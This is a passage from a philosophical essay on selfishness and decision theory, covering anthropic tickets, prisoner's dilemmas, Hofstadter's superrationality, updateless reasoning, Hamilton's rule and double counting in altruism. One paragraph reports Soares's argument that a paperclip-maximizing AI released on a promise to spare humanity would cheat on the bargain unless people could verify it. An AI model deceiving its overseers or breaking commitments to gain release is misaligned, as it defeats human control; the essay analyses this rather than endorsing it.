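The concern and the hostility cancel, leaving a woman who is indifferent to her copy and pays up to 50 cents. But the hostile woman minds losing *x* on heads whether the machine makes Ann or Beth, so the calculation already treats whoever exists on heads as "me" and doesn't independently support the lower price.

Suppose instead that a hostile Ann is pleased when Beth loses money, even in a world that contains only Beth. On heads, she is equally likely to lose *x* herself or to be pleased by Beth's loss of *x*, so these cancel too, and her expected value is 0 at every price. An even mixture of this hostility and concern for the total has an expected value of ½ × (1 − 3*x*/2), which is positive up to 67 cents. The mixture reproduces psychological or physical selfishness depending on how Ann regards the woman who might have existed in her place, so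 she can't use it to decide which kind of selfishness to adopt.

### Is selfishness or decision theory at fault?

Physical and psychological selfishness are both consistent. Each ranks all the outcomes, and anthropic decision theory then gives a definite price for the ticket. In a life without copies, physically selfish and psychologically selfish people would do the same things, so the ordinary meaning of "selfish" doesn't favour either.

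Decision theory can't settle the choice between them. If a theory evaluates policies from before the toss, its recommendation depends on how much Ann minds a loss in a world where Beth exists instead of her. "I care only about myself" doesn't specify this, because before the toss it isn't yet fixed who "I" is. A theory that starts from inside the cell avoids this question but requires the probability that the coin landed tails, which halfers and thirders dispute.

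Ann's values are therefore incomplete rather than contradictory, and unselfish values can be incomplete in a similar way. Someone who wants people to do well still has to choose between total and average welfare, and that choice determines whether they buy the ticket at 60 cents. They can make it by thinking about how to combine different people's welfare, whereas Ann has to decide whose welfare counts as her own. Armstrong goes further and concludes that selfishness is "not a stable concept", because agents who can change their definition of it will want to.

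Ruth can leave the question open because she already exists and knows which person she is. A woman in the cell has to answer it before she can name a price, and she can't justify any answer just by saying that she is selfish.

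## Two selfish players in a prisoner's dilemma: can they cooperate without caring about each other?

Ruth and Sam agree to swap goods in secret. Each will leave a bag in the woods and pick up the other's, and they will never deal with each other again. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, uses a trade like this to explain the prisoner's dilemma. Leaving a full bag counts as cooperating, and leaving an empty one counts as defecting. Under the standard payoffs, each player gets 3 if both bags are full and 1 if both are empty. If only one bag is empty, the player who left it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

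Ruth leaves an empty bag because that is better for her whatever Sam does. Sam reasons the same way, so they go home with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Parfit called rational egoism *directly collectively self-defeating* in such cases, meaning that if everyone successfully follows it, each person does worse than if nobody did. In the desert, Ruth would have been better off with a different disposition, but here she would have got 0 if she alone had filled her bag.

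### Does egoism fail by its own standards?

An egoist can reply, as in Gauthier's ten-person case, that Ruth did the best she could and that her loss is due to Sam.

Parfit imagines a group of people who always cooperate answering that they are better off than the egoists, even if self-interest is all that counts. The egoists reply that each cooperator still does worse than he could have done, and is merely lucky to live among fools. Parfit thinks the cooperators have a point, because they do better as a group even though each does worse than he could have. Egoism gives Ruth the aim that her life go well, no matter who makes it go well. If she and Sam both fill their bags, they achieve the aims egoism gives them better than if they both follow egoism.

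Even so, Parfit denied that egoism fails by its own standards, because it is an account of what each person has reason to do, not a code for groups. If egoists had to vote on what schools should teach, each would vote for some form of morality for selfish reasons, since each would gain more from other people's restraint than he lost by his own.

Less selfish theories have the same problem. Suppose two parents can't communicate, and each can protect either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater one. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the greater harm. Ruth's nephew Leo used the present-aim theory to defend his refusal to save, and that theory can defeat itself over time. Parfit gave his own untidiness as an example. Tidying up never served what he wanted at that moment, but because he never did it, he achieved less at every later time.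 So if Ruth objects that Leo's outlook makes him worse off over the years, he can reply that hers makes both her and Sam worse off.

Selfish people have ordinary ways out of the dilemma. They can pay someone to punish cheats, or acquire Gauthier's disposition to cooperate. If they expect to meet again, each can make future cooperation depend on the other cooperating now. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a tournament in which computer programs submitted by game theorists played each other in repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 200 rounds. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied the other program's previous move.

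An egoist can play Tit for Tat without any goodwill, but she will want to stop when the end is near. If Ruth secretly learned that Sam had a month to live, she would leave an empty bag. If both players know which round is the last, each has reason to defect in it. They then have nothing to protect by cooperating in the round before, so each has reason to defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

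### Hofstadter's twenty letters

Hofstadter thought that reason alone could help them. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each for a single choice, to cooperate or defect, which would count against all nineteen others at the standard payoffs in dollars. He told them to get as much money for themselves as possible and not to consult anyone. His argument for cooperating goes like this:

1. The players are all rational, they all face the same situation, and they all know this.
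2. If reasoning settles what one of them should do, it settles it the same way for everyone.
3. So either all of them will cooperate or all of them will defect.
4. Each gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects.
5. So a player who cares only about her own money should cooperate.

Hofstadter called players *superrational* if they reason this way and count on one another to do the same. He denied that the argument involves telepathy. Two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without affecting each other. If a child finds a mistake and changes her answer from 49 to 39, she should now expect the other child to have written 39, but she hasn't changed the other child's answer.

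Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that if Ruth, an egoist, reasons her way to an exception such as "everyone should cooperate except Ruth", she should expect the other players to exempt themselves too, because they have the same motive. Choosing at random doesn't help either. If two players each cooperate with probability *p*, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which rises steadily from 1 when *p* is 0 to 3 when *p* is 1.

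Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends, including Axelrod, defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some cooperated for reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international magazine to name him as a defector.

The fourteen who defected may have reasoned well. Someone can accept that rational players will all choose alike and conclude that they will all defect, because defecting is the rational choice. Hofstadter's last step assumes that Ruth may choose as if she were picking between everyone cooperating and everyone defecting. Whether she may do that depends on her decision theory.

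### Playing against an exact twin

In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie imagines walking up to what looks like a huge mirror and touching flesh instead of glass. The universe is symmetrical, and he has touched a perfect double who does whatever he does. If Leslie kills a bird with a stone, a second bird dies on the other side. He can ensure the second death without causing it, which he calls "quasi-causation".

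Now suppose Ruth's partner in the woods is an exact copy of her, and both are purely selfish.

If Ruth reasons causally, she defects by leaving an empty bag, because her twin has either filled the other bag or not, and nothing Ruth does can change that. David Lewis defended this view, and held that defecting is rational no matter how similar the two players are or how sure they are that they will choose alike.

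An evidential reasoner fills her bag even if she doesn't care about her twin. If she fills it, her twin has almost certainly done the same and she gets 3, while if she leaves it empty, she can expect 1.

An updateless reasoner who also thinks evidentially cooperates too, and would do so even after hearing that the others will defect. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' replies to a letter like Hofstadter's and reliably tells each of them that nearly all the others will defect. An ordinary evidential reasoner then defects, because her own choice is no longer evidence about theirs. If everyone reasons this way, the forecast is self-fulfilling. Players who decided to cooperate before hearing the forecast, and stick to that policy, avoid this outcome.

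Causal reasoners can also cooperate with a twin if they commit to it before the twin is made. If the machine will copy Ruth tonight, she can commit now to filling her bag, and both women will wake up bound by that commitment. But this can't help her with a twin who already exists, or with Sam.

No experiment can settle who is right. If Ruth and her twin both cooperate and get 3 each, a causal theorist will say that Ruth would have got 5 by defecting, and nobody can observe whether she would have.

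A common objection to evidential reasoning involves a gene that gives people throat abscesses and also makes them chew gum. Gum protects against the abscesses, but most people who chew it have the gene and die young. An evidential reasoner seemingly has to refuse the gum, because chewing it would be evidence of having the gene. Oesterheld answers that the gene probably works by giving people a craving. Someone who decides after studying the figures may learn little about her genes from her decision, whereas Ruth and her twin choose alike because they reason the same way. The objection therefore need not count against cooperating with a twin, but Ruth does have to ask why two choices tend to match before she relies on the match.

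### How alike do the players have to be?

Sam isn't Ruth's twin. Suppose he will make the same choice as Ruth with probability *c*, whichever choice she makes. If she cooperates, she gets 3 when he matches her and 0 when he doesn't:

3 × *c* + 0 × (1 − *c*) = 3*c*

If she defects, she gets 1 when he matches her and 5 when he doesn't:

1 × *c* + 5 × (1 − *c*) = 5 − 4*c*

Cooperating is better if 3*c* is greater than 5 − 4*c*, which means that *c* must be more than 5/7, or about 71%.

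| Chance that Sam matches her | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 1.5 | 3 |
| **60%** | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| **5/7** | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| **80%** | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| **100%** | 3 | 1 |

The threshold depends on the payoffs. In one of Leslie's examples, two prisoners get a million minutes of freedom each if both keep silent, and confessing adds just one minute. Silence is then the better choice if the chance that both prisoners choose alike is above 50.00005%.

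The calculation also assumes that Sam is as likely to match Ruth's cooperation as her defection. More generally, let *a* be the probability that he cooperates if she does, and *b* the probability that he cooperates if she defects. She should cooperate if 3*a* is greater than 1 + 4*b*. If *b* is 30%, the share of Hofstadter's friends who cooperated, *a* has to be above 73%. If *b* is 50% or more, no value of *a* is high enough.

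Ordinary people's choices are probably not linked this closely. Hofstadter's twenty friends form 190 pairs, and in 106 of them (56%) both people made the same choice. That figure reflects how the group split, and doesn't measure how much one person's decision reveals about another's. One of the twenty, Scott Buresh, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time and inferred that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then defected because it would pay him about three times as much. He treated his wavering, but not his final decision, as evidence about the others.

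Oesterheld thinks people usually know enough about one another that their own choices give them little further evidence about what others will do. Someone who cooperates because of Hofstadter's argument also gets no evidence from that choice about people who have never heard of the argument or who dismiss it. If Sam is one of those people, a selfish evidential reasoner should leave him an empty bag.

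The argument works better for Blue and Green, the two women who wake up after the machine has copied Ruth. In the earlier case, only Blue had a choice, so Green had nothing to offer her. Suppose instead that each can keep one unit of pleasure or give the other two, and that *c* is the probability that Green makes the same choice as Blue. Giving is then worth 2*c* to Blue and keeping is worth 1 + 2(1 − *c*), so she should give if *c* is above 75%. Two women with the same memories and character might well be that likely to choose alike. They could then settle this conflict without changing their values.

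In large groups, cooperating can pay even when the players' choices are much more weakly linked. In Oesterheld's version of the twenty letters, each player can either keep $5 or give $2 to each of the nineteen others. Cooperating pays if it makes each of the others more likely to cooperate by about 13 percentage points, since 19 × $2 × 0.132 is just over $5. With a million others, about 0.00025 percentage points would be enough.

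### Cooperating with people in other galaxies

Oesterheld proposed in 2017 that people could cooperate in this way with beings they will never meet. The universe is probably vast and may contain enormous numbers of agents who reason about such problems the way we do. If Ruth's cooperation made each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she could expect ten million more cooperators.

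Cooperating with distant agents means promoting what they care about in one's own part of the universe. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a place where little suffering is left. With the same effort, this person could do 1 unit of good for that cause or 100 units for agents elsewhere who value art and science. Somewhere else, an art lover may have plenty of art and many easy opportunities to relieve suffering. If they reason alike and each helps the other's cause, both causes gain.

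This offers Ruth almost nothing. One of Oesterheld's conditions for taking part is caring about what happens where the other participants live. Nobody in another galaxy can relieve Ruth's toothache or bring customers into her shop, and she can do nothing for egoists there either. She could gain only if she valued everyone who fitted a description of her, wherever they were, and the distant universe contained such people. That would be an odd kind of selfishness, since she would never feel any of their pleasures.

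In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues use distant agents to argue that altruists should usually act as evidential decision theory recommends, even if they think the theory is probably wrong. In their example, box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected you to take only B, and nothing otherwise. By evidential reasoning, taking only B saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. By causal reasoning, taking both saves exactly one more life.

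Suppose you are 99% sure that causal decision theory is right. If you weight each difference by your confidence in the theory behind it, taking both boxes wins by 0.99 to 0.088. The evidential side would have to be 11.25 times as large to match the causal side. Now suppose that other people face the same choice, and that your taking one box makes each of them 1% more likely to do so. Each of them adds 1% of 8.8 lives to the evidential side and nothing to the causal side, because you don't cause their choices. About 1,025 such people are enough to make taking one box the better choice, and the future could contain far more than that.

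The argument assumes that people who are unsure about decision theory should hedge in this way, and MacAskill and colleagues admit that this leads to a regress, because people can also be unsure how to hedge. It also assumes that you care about the lives other people save. Suppose the boxes held money for Ruth in the same proportions. Strangers' winnings would be worth nothing to her, however many of them won when she did. The stakes would stay at 8.8 to 1, and she should take one box only if she thought evidential decision theory had more than about a 10% chance of being right. Correlated agents raise the stakes for an egoist only when their choices affect what she gets, as Sam's does.

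### Who gets left out

Ruth has a selfish reason to cooperate only if her choice is evidence about another choice that affects her. Her kindness to a hen is no evidence about how anyone will treat her, since hens don't reason about prisoner's dilemmas. Oesterheld accepts that superrational cooperators can leave out everyone who doesn't reason as they do. They don't risk being left out themselves by this rule, because they do reason that way.

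People who will live after Ruth's death can reason, but they can't do anything for her. Oesterheld shows that this need not rule out cooperation. In one example, players stand in a long line, and each can keep $2 or give $5 to the next player. Nobody can repay the player before them. But if the players think alike and don't know their places, a player who gives can expect the player before her to have given too, so she expects $5 if she gives and only $2 if she keeps the money.

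Once the players know their places in line, they may stop giving. The first player has nobody before her, so she keeps her $2. The second player realizes this and keeps his, and so on. Only players who stick to the policy that looked best before they knew their places would go on giving.

Ruth knows which generation she belongs to and can see what earlier ones left her. Even if she were updateless, she would need to believe that people in the past reasoned as she does, but almost none of them had heard of superrationality. So this argument gives her hardly any selfish reason to leave the world in good order for strangers.

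Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, argues more generally that cooperative decision theories do not make agents kind. An agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem does so for the money, and will take both if the predictor has filled them regardless of its choice. It will also defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

Soares was answering people who hope that an AI that cares only about making paperclips would leave humanity part of the universe in return for its release. The AI would gain from keeping this bargain only if people could tell whether it would keep it, and would release it only if so. If people would release it either way, it makes more paperclips by cheating. Ruth would likewise cheat a driver who couldn't read her face.

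### Defectors in hiding

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, has pointed out a case that counts against adopting it. Imagine a large population in which nearly everyone is an updateless cooperator, a few people reason causally, and nobody can tell which kind of person they are facing. Strangers meet in pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma. If *d* is the share of causal reasoners, the average payoffs are:

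Cooperator: 3(1 − *d*)

Defector: 5(1 − *d*) + *d* = 5 − 4*d*

If 1% of the population defects, cooperators average 2.97 and defectors 4.96. Defectors do better whatever the value of *d*.

Cooperating makes sense for the cooperators, given their own values, because their choices are correlated. If one of them reasoned her way to defecting, the rest would too, and everyone would get 1. Cooperating is therefore better for them as long as 3(1 − *d*) is greater than 1, so defectors must make up less than two thirds of the population. The defectors have no reason to change either. Someone who expects to meet Omega, the predictor in the counterfactual mugging, wants to become updateless, but a hidden defector would lose about 2 points a game by doing so.

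One reply is that the defectors do better because they are a small group, not because of their decision theory. If 1% of the cooperators woke up in red rooms and the rest in blue ones, those in red rooms could also reason that defecting would benefit them, since the people in blue rooms would have no reason to follow them. This doesn't remove the whole puzzle, because a few updateless people among many causal reasoners have no such advantage. They get 1 like everyone else, since nobody will cooperate with them.

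Another reply is that the hidden defectors are like people who can get away with cheating when everyone else believes they can't. That defends the cooperators' way of deciding, but it gives a selfish cheat no reason to adopt it. Dai counts this as a problem, because a major argument for updateless theory was that causal reasoners would want to become more like updateless ones. If Ruth already reasons causally and nobody can tell, she does best to keep doing so and hope that her neighbours are superrational. She could ask whether other causal reasoners would make the same choice, but that would matter only if she already treated her own choices as evidence about other people's.

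## A kind person who also cooperates: is the same good counted twice?

Nora runs the bakery next to Ruth's shop. She cares about other people for their own sake, though only a quarter as much as she cares about herself. She has also come to believe that people who reason alike can cooperate for selfish reasons. Nora was already inclined to do Sam favours, and now that she thinks her choices are linked to his, she does him more.

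Richard Ngo, who writes about AI and decision theory, has suggested that there is something wrong with this. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Cooperation paid among our ancestors.
2. Evolution didn't teach them why it paid. It made them care about one another, and they cooperated as a result.
3. Nora's concern for Sam therefore already reflects the advantages of cooperating with him.
4. If she is kinder still because of decision theory, she counts those advantages again.

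Ngo doesn't think the double counting is complete. Many people sacrifice far more for animals or future generations than decision theory would justify for the selfish part of them. He allows that an extreme kind of updateless reasoning might make even these sacrifices selfishly rational, but he doubts that anyone will show that such reasoning is compulsory.

One reader answered that two reasons for the same act both count. If you like the taste of kale and then learn that it is healthy, you have more reason to eat it. Human tastes probably evolved because they led people to nourishing food, but the pleasure and the nourishment are still separate benefits.

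That is right about someone who enjoys the taste. But imagine a hungry traveller who doesn't care about flavour and tastes wild plants only to guess how nourishing they are. Once he has a guidebook that lists their nutritional value, he shouldn't give a plant extra credit for tasting good, because he can now look up what he used taste to estimate. So we need to know whether Nora's concern for Sam is like the first person's enjoyment of the taste or like the traveller's use of taste to estimate something else.

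### The price of a favour

Suppose Nora can do Sam a favour that lowers her welfare by *k* and raises his by *b*. Sam will have a chance to do her the same kind of favour, and the probability that he does it is higher by *ρ* if she does hers. If he would help 40% of the time when she helps and 15% of the time when she doesn't, *ρ* is 0.25. Nora gives Sam's welfare a weight of *α*.

Ruth gives Sam's welfare no weight. She pays *k* and can expect *ρb* in return, so she helps when *ρb* is greater than *k*, or:

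*b*/*k* > 1/*ρ*

Someone who cares about Sam but ignores the link between their choices helps when *αb* is greater than *k*, or:

*b*/*k* > 1/*α*

Nora takes account of both. The favour changes her own welfare by −*k* + *ρb*. It changes Sam's by *b* − *ρk*, because he gets the benefit but is also more likely to bear the cost of a favour himself. She therefore helps when:

−*k* + *ρb* + *α*(*b* − *ρk*) > 0

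which rearranges to:

*b*/*k* > (1 + *αρ*)/(*α* + *ρ*)

The table shows how many times greater than the cost the benefit has to be:

| | Weight on Sam (*α*) | Link (*ρ*) | Benefit must exceed cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | 0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| **Kind, ignores the link** | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
| **Nora** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.125 |
| **Cares about Sam as much as herself** | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| **Nora, if Sam always matches her** | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

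Someone who cares about Sam as much as herself already does any favour that does more good than harm, so learning that Sam's choices are linked to hers doesn't change what she does. If Sam always matches Nora, her kindness makes no difference, because Ruth would do the same favours without it. Combining kindness with the link makes a difference only when both are partial, as they usually are.

If a favour costs 1 and is worth 3, Ruth refuses to do it, because she would lose 0.25 on average. Nora would lose 0.25 too, but Sam would gain 2.75. At a quarter weight, his gain is worth about 0.69 to her, so she comes out about 0.44 ahead by her own values. She has made no mistake, because *α* measures how much Sam matters to her and *ρ* measures how his behaviour varies with hers, even though both happen to be 0.25.

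But suppose Nora is as selfish as Ruth, and gives Sam a quarter weight only as a rule of thumb, because she has noticed that doing favours raises her chance of getting them back by about a quarter. The rule works well on its own, since by following it she helps exactly when Ruth would. If she then reads about decision theory and adds the link as a further reason to help, she counts the same quarter twice. She will do favours that leave Sam 3 better off and her 1 worse off. After a hundred of them she will be 25 worse off overall, and she doesn't value what Sam has gained.

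Ngo's argument explains why evolution made Nora kind, but her own reason for being kind may be different. To find out whether she is using a rule of thumb, she could ask whether she would still want Sam to do well if she learned that he was moving abroad and could never help her again. A person using a rule of thumb would drop it then, just as the traveller ignores flavour once he has the guidebook.

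The two quarters may be separate even in an evolutionary explanation of cooperation. Van Cleve and Akçay (2012), in *Pathways to social evolution*, derive the same formula for the spread of cooperation among animals, with *relatedness* in place of Nora's concern. Relatedness measures how much more often cooperators meet other cooperators than they would by chance, for example because relatives live near one another. The link is the probability that an animal copies its partner's last move. Van Cleve and Akçay conclude that relatedness and responsiveness make distinct contributions. So if Nora's kindness evolved because her ancestors lived among relatives, and Sam returns favours because he responds to how people treat him, the two traits would have contributed separately to the spread of cooperation. Ngo's third step requires that Nora's kindness evolved in response to the same link she is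 now adding.

### A slip in the biology of altruism

Biologists have run into this kind of double counting in their calculations. In 1964 William Hamilton explained how a gene for helping relatives could spread despite the cost to the helper. *Hamilton's rule*, as *The inclusive fitness controversy* states it, is that a trait spreads if and only if *rb* − *c* > 0, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *r* their relatedness. In 1971 he suggested a quick way to apply the idea to games like the prisoner's dilemma, by adding to each animal's payoff a fraction *r* of its partner's.

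Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, compares this shortcut with a direct calculation. When relatives meet, an animal that cooperates is more likely to have a partner that cooperates. To calculate correctly how well cooperators do, we must therefore weight the payoff from each kind of partner by the probability of meeting that partner *given* that one cooperates. Evidential decision theory uses the same formula for a person's choices.

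In Hamilton's own sibling example, the shortcut gives each strategy a value of 3 when cooperators are rare, while the direct calculation gives each a 2. Skyrms suspects some double counting, but it doesn't affect the comparison here, since the two strategies are equal under both methods.

It does do harm in a game between clones, where *r* is 1. The first number in each cell is the animal's own payoff, and the second is the total after adding its partner's:

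| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 → 6 | 1 → 8 |
| **Defect** | 7 → 8 | 2 → 4 |

Under the second set of payoffs, an animal should defect if its partner cooperates, and the population should end up as a mixture of cooperators and defectors. But clones always act alike, so a cooperator always gets 3, a defector always gets 2, and the population ends up with only cooperators.

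The shortcut replaces a fact about who meets whom with concern for the partner. Concern is often a good substitute, but it can fail even when two players care about each other as much as themselves. If Nora and a perfect copy of her played this game with that much concern, each would ideally want one of them to cooperate and the other to defect, for a total of 8. But if they always choose alike, they can't reach that total, and they do best to cooperate. To see this, they have to know that their choices are linked as well as care about each other.

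### Paying a rescuer: kindness or selfishness?

So far, Nora's kindness and her way of deciding have been two separate facts about her. Silas Barta argued in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* that behaviour may not reveal which of them is at work. In his version of Parfit's desert case, a perfect predictor rescues a dying traveller only if it foresees that the traveller will later pay it one cent. Somebody who survives and pays could be either of two people:

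- someone who cares about the rescuer as well as herself, and would rather the rescuer had the cent
- someone who cares only about herself, but has a way of deciding that gets her out of deserts

Barta prefers the second explanation because it assumes less. Any survivor must have a way of deciding that passes the predictor's test, but the first explanation also assumes that she values the rescuer's welfare.

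Barta then extends the argument to parents. Natural selection takes the place of the predictor, because parents who neglected their children left few descendants. A mother who goes hungry to feed her son might value his welfare, or she might value only her own but be limited to ways of deciding that survived natural selection. Barta offers the same two explanations for people who won't betray a partner in crime. He argues that the behaviour people praise as moral is very close to what a selfish being with a good decision theory would do, though he says he doesn't mean to be cynical about parents.

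If this describes Nora, Ngo's worry disappears. She has only one reason to help Sam, and "caring" is her name for how it feels.

One critic preferred to leave decision theory alone and suppose that natural selection had adjusted what people want. On this view, people evolved to be bad liars and to hate breaking promises. The driver can see that the traveller is probably sincere, and the traveller pays because breaking her word would feel worse than losing the money. Parents look after their children because they want them to do well. Another commenter urged anyone interested in updateless theories to study Hamilton's rule, because it already gave biologists a precise account of why animals make sacrifices for their relatives without involving a perfect predictor.

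But Hamilton's rule is compatible with both explanations. It gives the conditions under which a tendency to help will spread, and those conditions are the same whether the tendency is a desire or a way of deciding. In its most general form, the rule even covers cases where helpers meet other helpers for reasons unrelated to kinship.

A better objection to Barta is that people care about things they can't affect. Suppose a dying mother hears that her son, whom she thought lost at sea, is alive on the other side of the world. She has no decision to make and will never see him again, but she is overjoyed. A theory of how she makes choices doesn't explain her joy, but the hypothesis that she wants him to live does. Barta could say that her joy is a side effect of whatever makes her look after him. But if that mechanism makes her want her son to do well even when she has nothing to decide, then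 she has the value that Barta's explanation was supposed to do without.

Barta's explanation is more convincing for the rescuer, since it is easy to imagine paying what you owe to someone you don't care about, as an updateless Ruth would pay the driver.

### Adding up what everybody wants

Welfare economists, who study how to judge whether a policy makes people better off overall, worry about a different kind of double counting, which happens when someone adds up a group's preferences.

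Suppose the village is considering a project that would benefit Clara by 10 and cost Dan 12. Nobody else is affected, so the project does more harm than good:

10 − 12 = −2

Two bystanders are fond of Clara, and each cares half as much about her gain as she does. Neither has any feelings about Dan. If the council adds up how strongly everyone favours or opposes the project, it gets:

10 − 12 + 5 + 5 = +8

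The project now looks worthwhile, although Clara gains and Dan loses just as much as before. The council has counted Clara's gain twice, once at full value for her and again at half value for each of her two friends.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to utilitarianism in the 1970s. He distinguished *personal* preferences, about what one gets oneself, from *external* preferences, about what others get. In his example, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts the admirers' preferences, each swimmer benefits from them as well as from his own. Dworkin thought this was unfair to the theatregoers, because how much their interests counted would depend on how popular they were.

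The total changes from −2 to +8 only because the bystanders care about one side. If each also gave Dan's loss half weight, each would add ½ × (10 − 12) = −1, and the total would be −4. The council would still overstate the net loss, but it would reach the right decision.

Whether the same good is counted twice also depends on what the bystanders' fives stand for. If the bystanders only hope that Clara gets her project, their fives count her gain again. But if they are happier when she does well, a council that wants to maximize happiness has to count their pleasure, because it is a further benefit to different people. Dworkin could still say that it is unfair for Dan to lose because Clara has more friends.

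When Nora gives Sam's welfare a quarter weight in her own decision, she counts his gain only once, so she isn't making the council's mistake. Someone would make that mistake if they had already counted Sam's gain in full and then added Nora's quarter on top.

### Kindness that makes things worse

In *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006), Corts uses a simple game to show two ways a group can fail to do better overall when its members care about one another. Neither involves counting anything twice.

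The first is that altruists can have trouble coordinating where selfish people wouldn't. In O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", a wife sells her hair to buy a chain for her husband's watch, while he sells the watch to buy combs for her hair. Suppose each gets 2 if neither sells. If only one sells, the seller gets 0 and the other gets 5, and if both sell, they get nothing. A selfish couple would keep what they have, because keeping is better for each of them whatever the other does, and their total would be 4. A couple who cared about each other equally would want exactly one of them to sell, for a total of 5. But if they are keeping their presents secret, neither knows which of them should sell, so they may both sell and end up with 0.

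Corts's second result is about people who care about others but care more about themselves, as most people do. Even when they have no trouble coordinating, they can do worse in total than selfish people would. Here is a made-up case. Sam is opening a workshop next to Nora's house, and must choose between a quiet trade and a noisy one. Nora then decides whether to help him with it:

| | Nora | Sam | Total |
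|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet trade, no help** | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| **Quiet trade, help** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **Noisy trade, no help** | −3 | 6 | 3 |
| **Noisy trade, help** | −5 | 20 | 15 |

Helping leaves Nora 2 worse off whichever trade Sam chooses. If both are selfish, she won't help, so Sam chooses the quiet trade and the total is 16.

Now suppose each cares half as much about the other as about themselves. Nora will help with either trade, because Sam gains at least 6 from it and half of that is more than 2, and Sam knows this. Counting his concern for Nora, the noisy trade is worth 20 − ½ × 5 = 17.5 to him and the quiet one is worth 14 + ½ × 6 = 17, so he chooses the noisy trade and the total falls to 15. If they cared about each other as much as about themselves, he would choose the quiet trade, she would help, and the total would be 20.

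Nora's kindness makes the noisy trade profitable, and Sam isn't kind enough to refuse it. So a little concern for others can be worse than none, though in this case a lot is best.

### Does Ruth avoid these errors?

If Ruth combines purely selfish values with a cooperative decision theory, she can't make the mistake Ngo describes, because her *α* is 0 and she has no concern for Sam that could duplicate the link between their choices. She helps when the benefit is more than 1/*ρ* times the cost.

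She could still double-count within *ρ*. Sam may return her favours partly because he is grateful and partly because he reasons as she does. If she estimates *ρ* by comparing how often he helps when she helps and when she doesn't, the figure already includes both reasons. Suppose it is 0.25, and she adds another 0.1 because gratitude seems like a separate reason. She will then do favours worth only about three times what she gives up, when she should require four times.

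The council would also avoid its error in a village of egoists if everyone reported only what the project would do for them. Clara would report +10, Dan −12 and the bystanders 0. But if the bystanders are cooperative egoists, they might vote for Clara's project without caring about her, reasoning that if they support it, people like her will probably support theirs. The council would then count her gain again. It can avoid this by adding up welfare instead of votes, which would also work in a village of altruists.

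As for Corts's results, a selfish Ruth in Nora's house wouldn't help with the workshop, and a selfish Sam would choose the quiet trade. They would avoid the loss that half-hearted kindness causes, but they would get a total of 16, while two people who cared about each other equally would get 20. They might do better if they agreed that Ruth would help and Sam would pay her 4 in return. If he still chose the quiet trade, each would end up with 10. Cooperative reasoning could help them trust each other to keep the deal.

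Ruth gives up every favour that has no link to her own welfare, which rules out nearly everything she might do for hens or future generations. Nora would still help them whenever the benefit was more than four times her own loss. If she adopted Ruth's values to avoid double counting, she would lose her reason to help them. She can avoid the error with less loss by keeping track of why she has each of her reasons.

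### Where values end and decision theory begins

In theory, what an agent wants is separate from how it decides. A kind person who ignores the link and a selfish person who relies on it have different values and reasons, but in the favours example both help when the recipient's benefit is more than four times the helper's loss.

Someone who watched them only in that example couldn't tell them apart. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, compare an agent that weights its partner's payoff by *r* with one that cares only about its own payoff but chooses as if its partner would copy it with probability *r*. They show that both agents help under the same condition, *rb* > *c*, when a favour is worth the same whatever the recipient does. The agents can choose differently when two favours together are worth more or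 less than the sum of their separate values.

For example, suppose helping costs 2 and gives the partner 3, each of them gets a bonus of 0.4 if both help, and *r* is ½. The partner will help. For the agent that cares about its partner, helping is worth 1.4 + ½ × 1.4 = 2.1 and refusing is worth 3 − ½ × 2 = 2, so it helps. The other agent gets 1.4 if it helps. If it refuses, it assumes a 50% chance that its partner refuses too, so refusing is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5, and it refuses. In the model, natural selection also favors refusing, and helpers die out.

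Economists have modelled something like the second agent and called it moral. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, argue that evolution favours people who give some weight to their own payoff and some to doing what would be right if everyone did the same. The second weight depends on how strongly people tend to meet others like themselves. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to their main result and a way to repair it. It also shows that if people can randomize, any evolutionarily stable preference will produce the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. So theorists haven't settled whether evolution would favour concern for others or a habit of considering what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

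People may have both of Nora's reasons. Van Leeuwen and Alger, in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, estimated the two separately from games that volunteers played in a laboratory. They could describe the volunteers well as two or three types, all of which gave some weight to what would happen if everyone acted alike and also disliked being ahead of others, being behind them, or both. This is some evidence that the two reasons are distinct in real people. But the economists treat "What if everyone did that?" as a preference, while Hofstadter treated much the same thought as reasoning open to people who want only money. The experiment can't show which of them is right.

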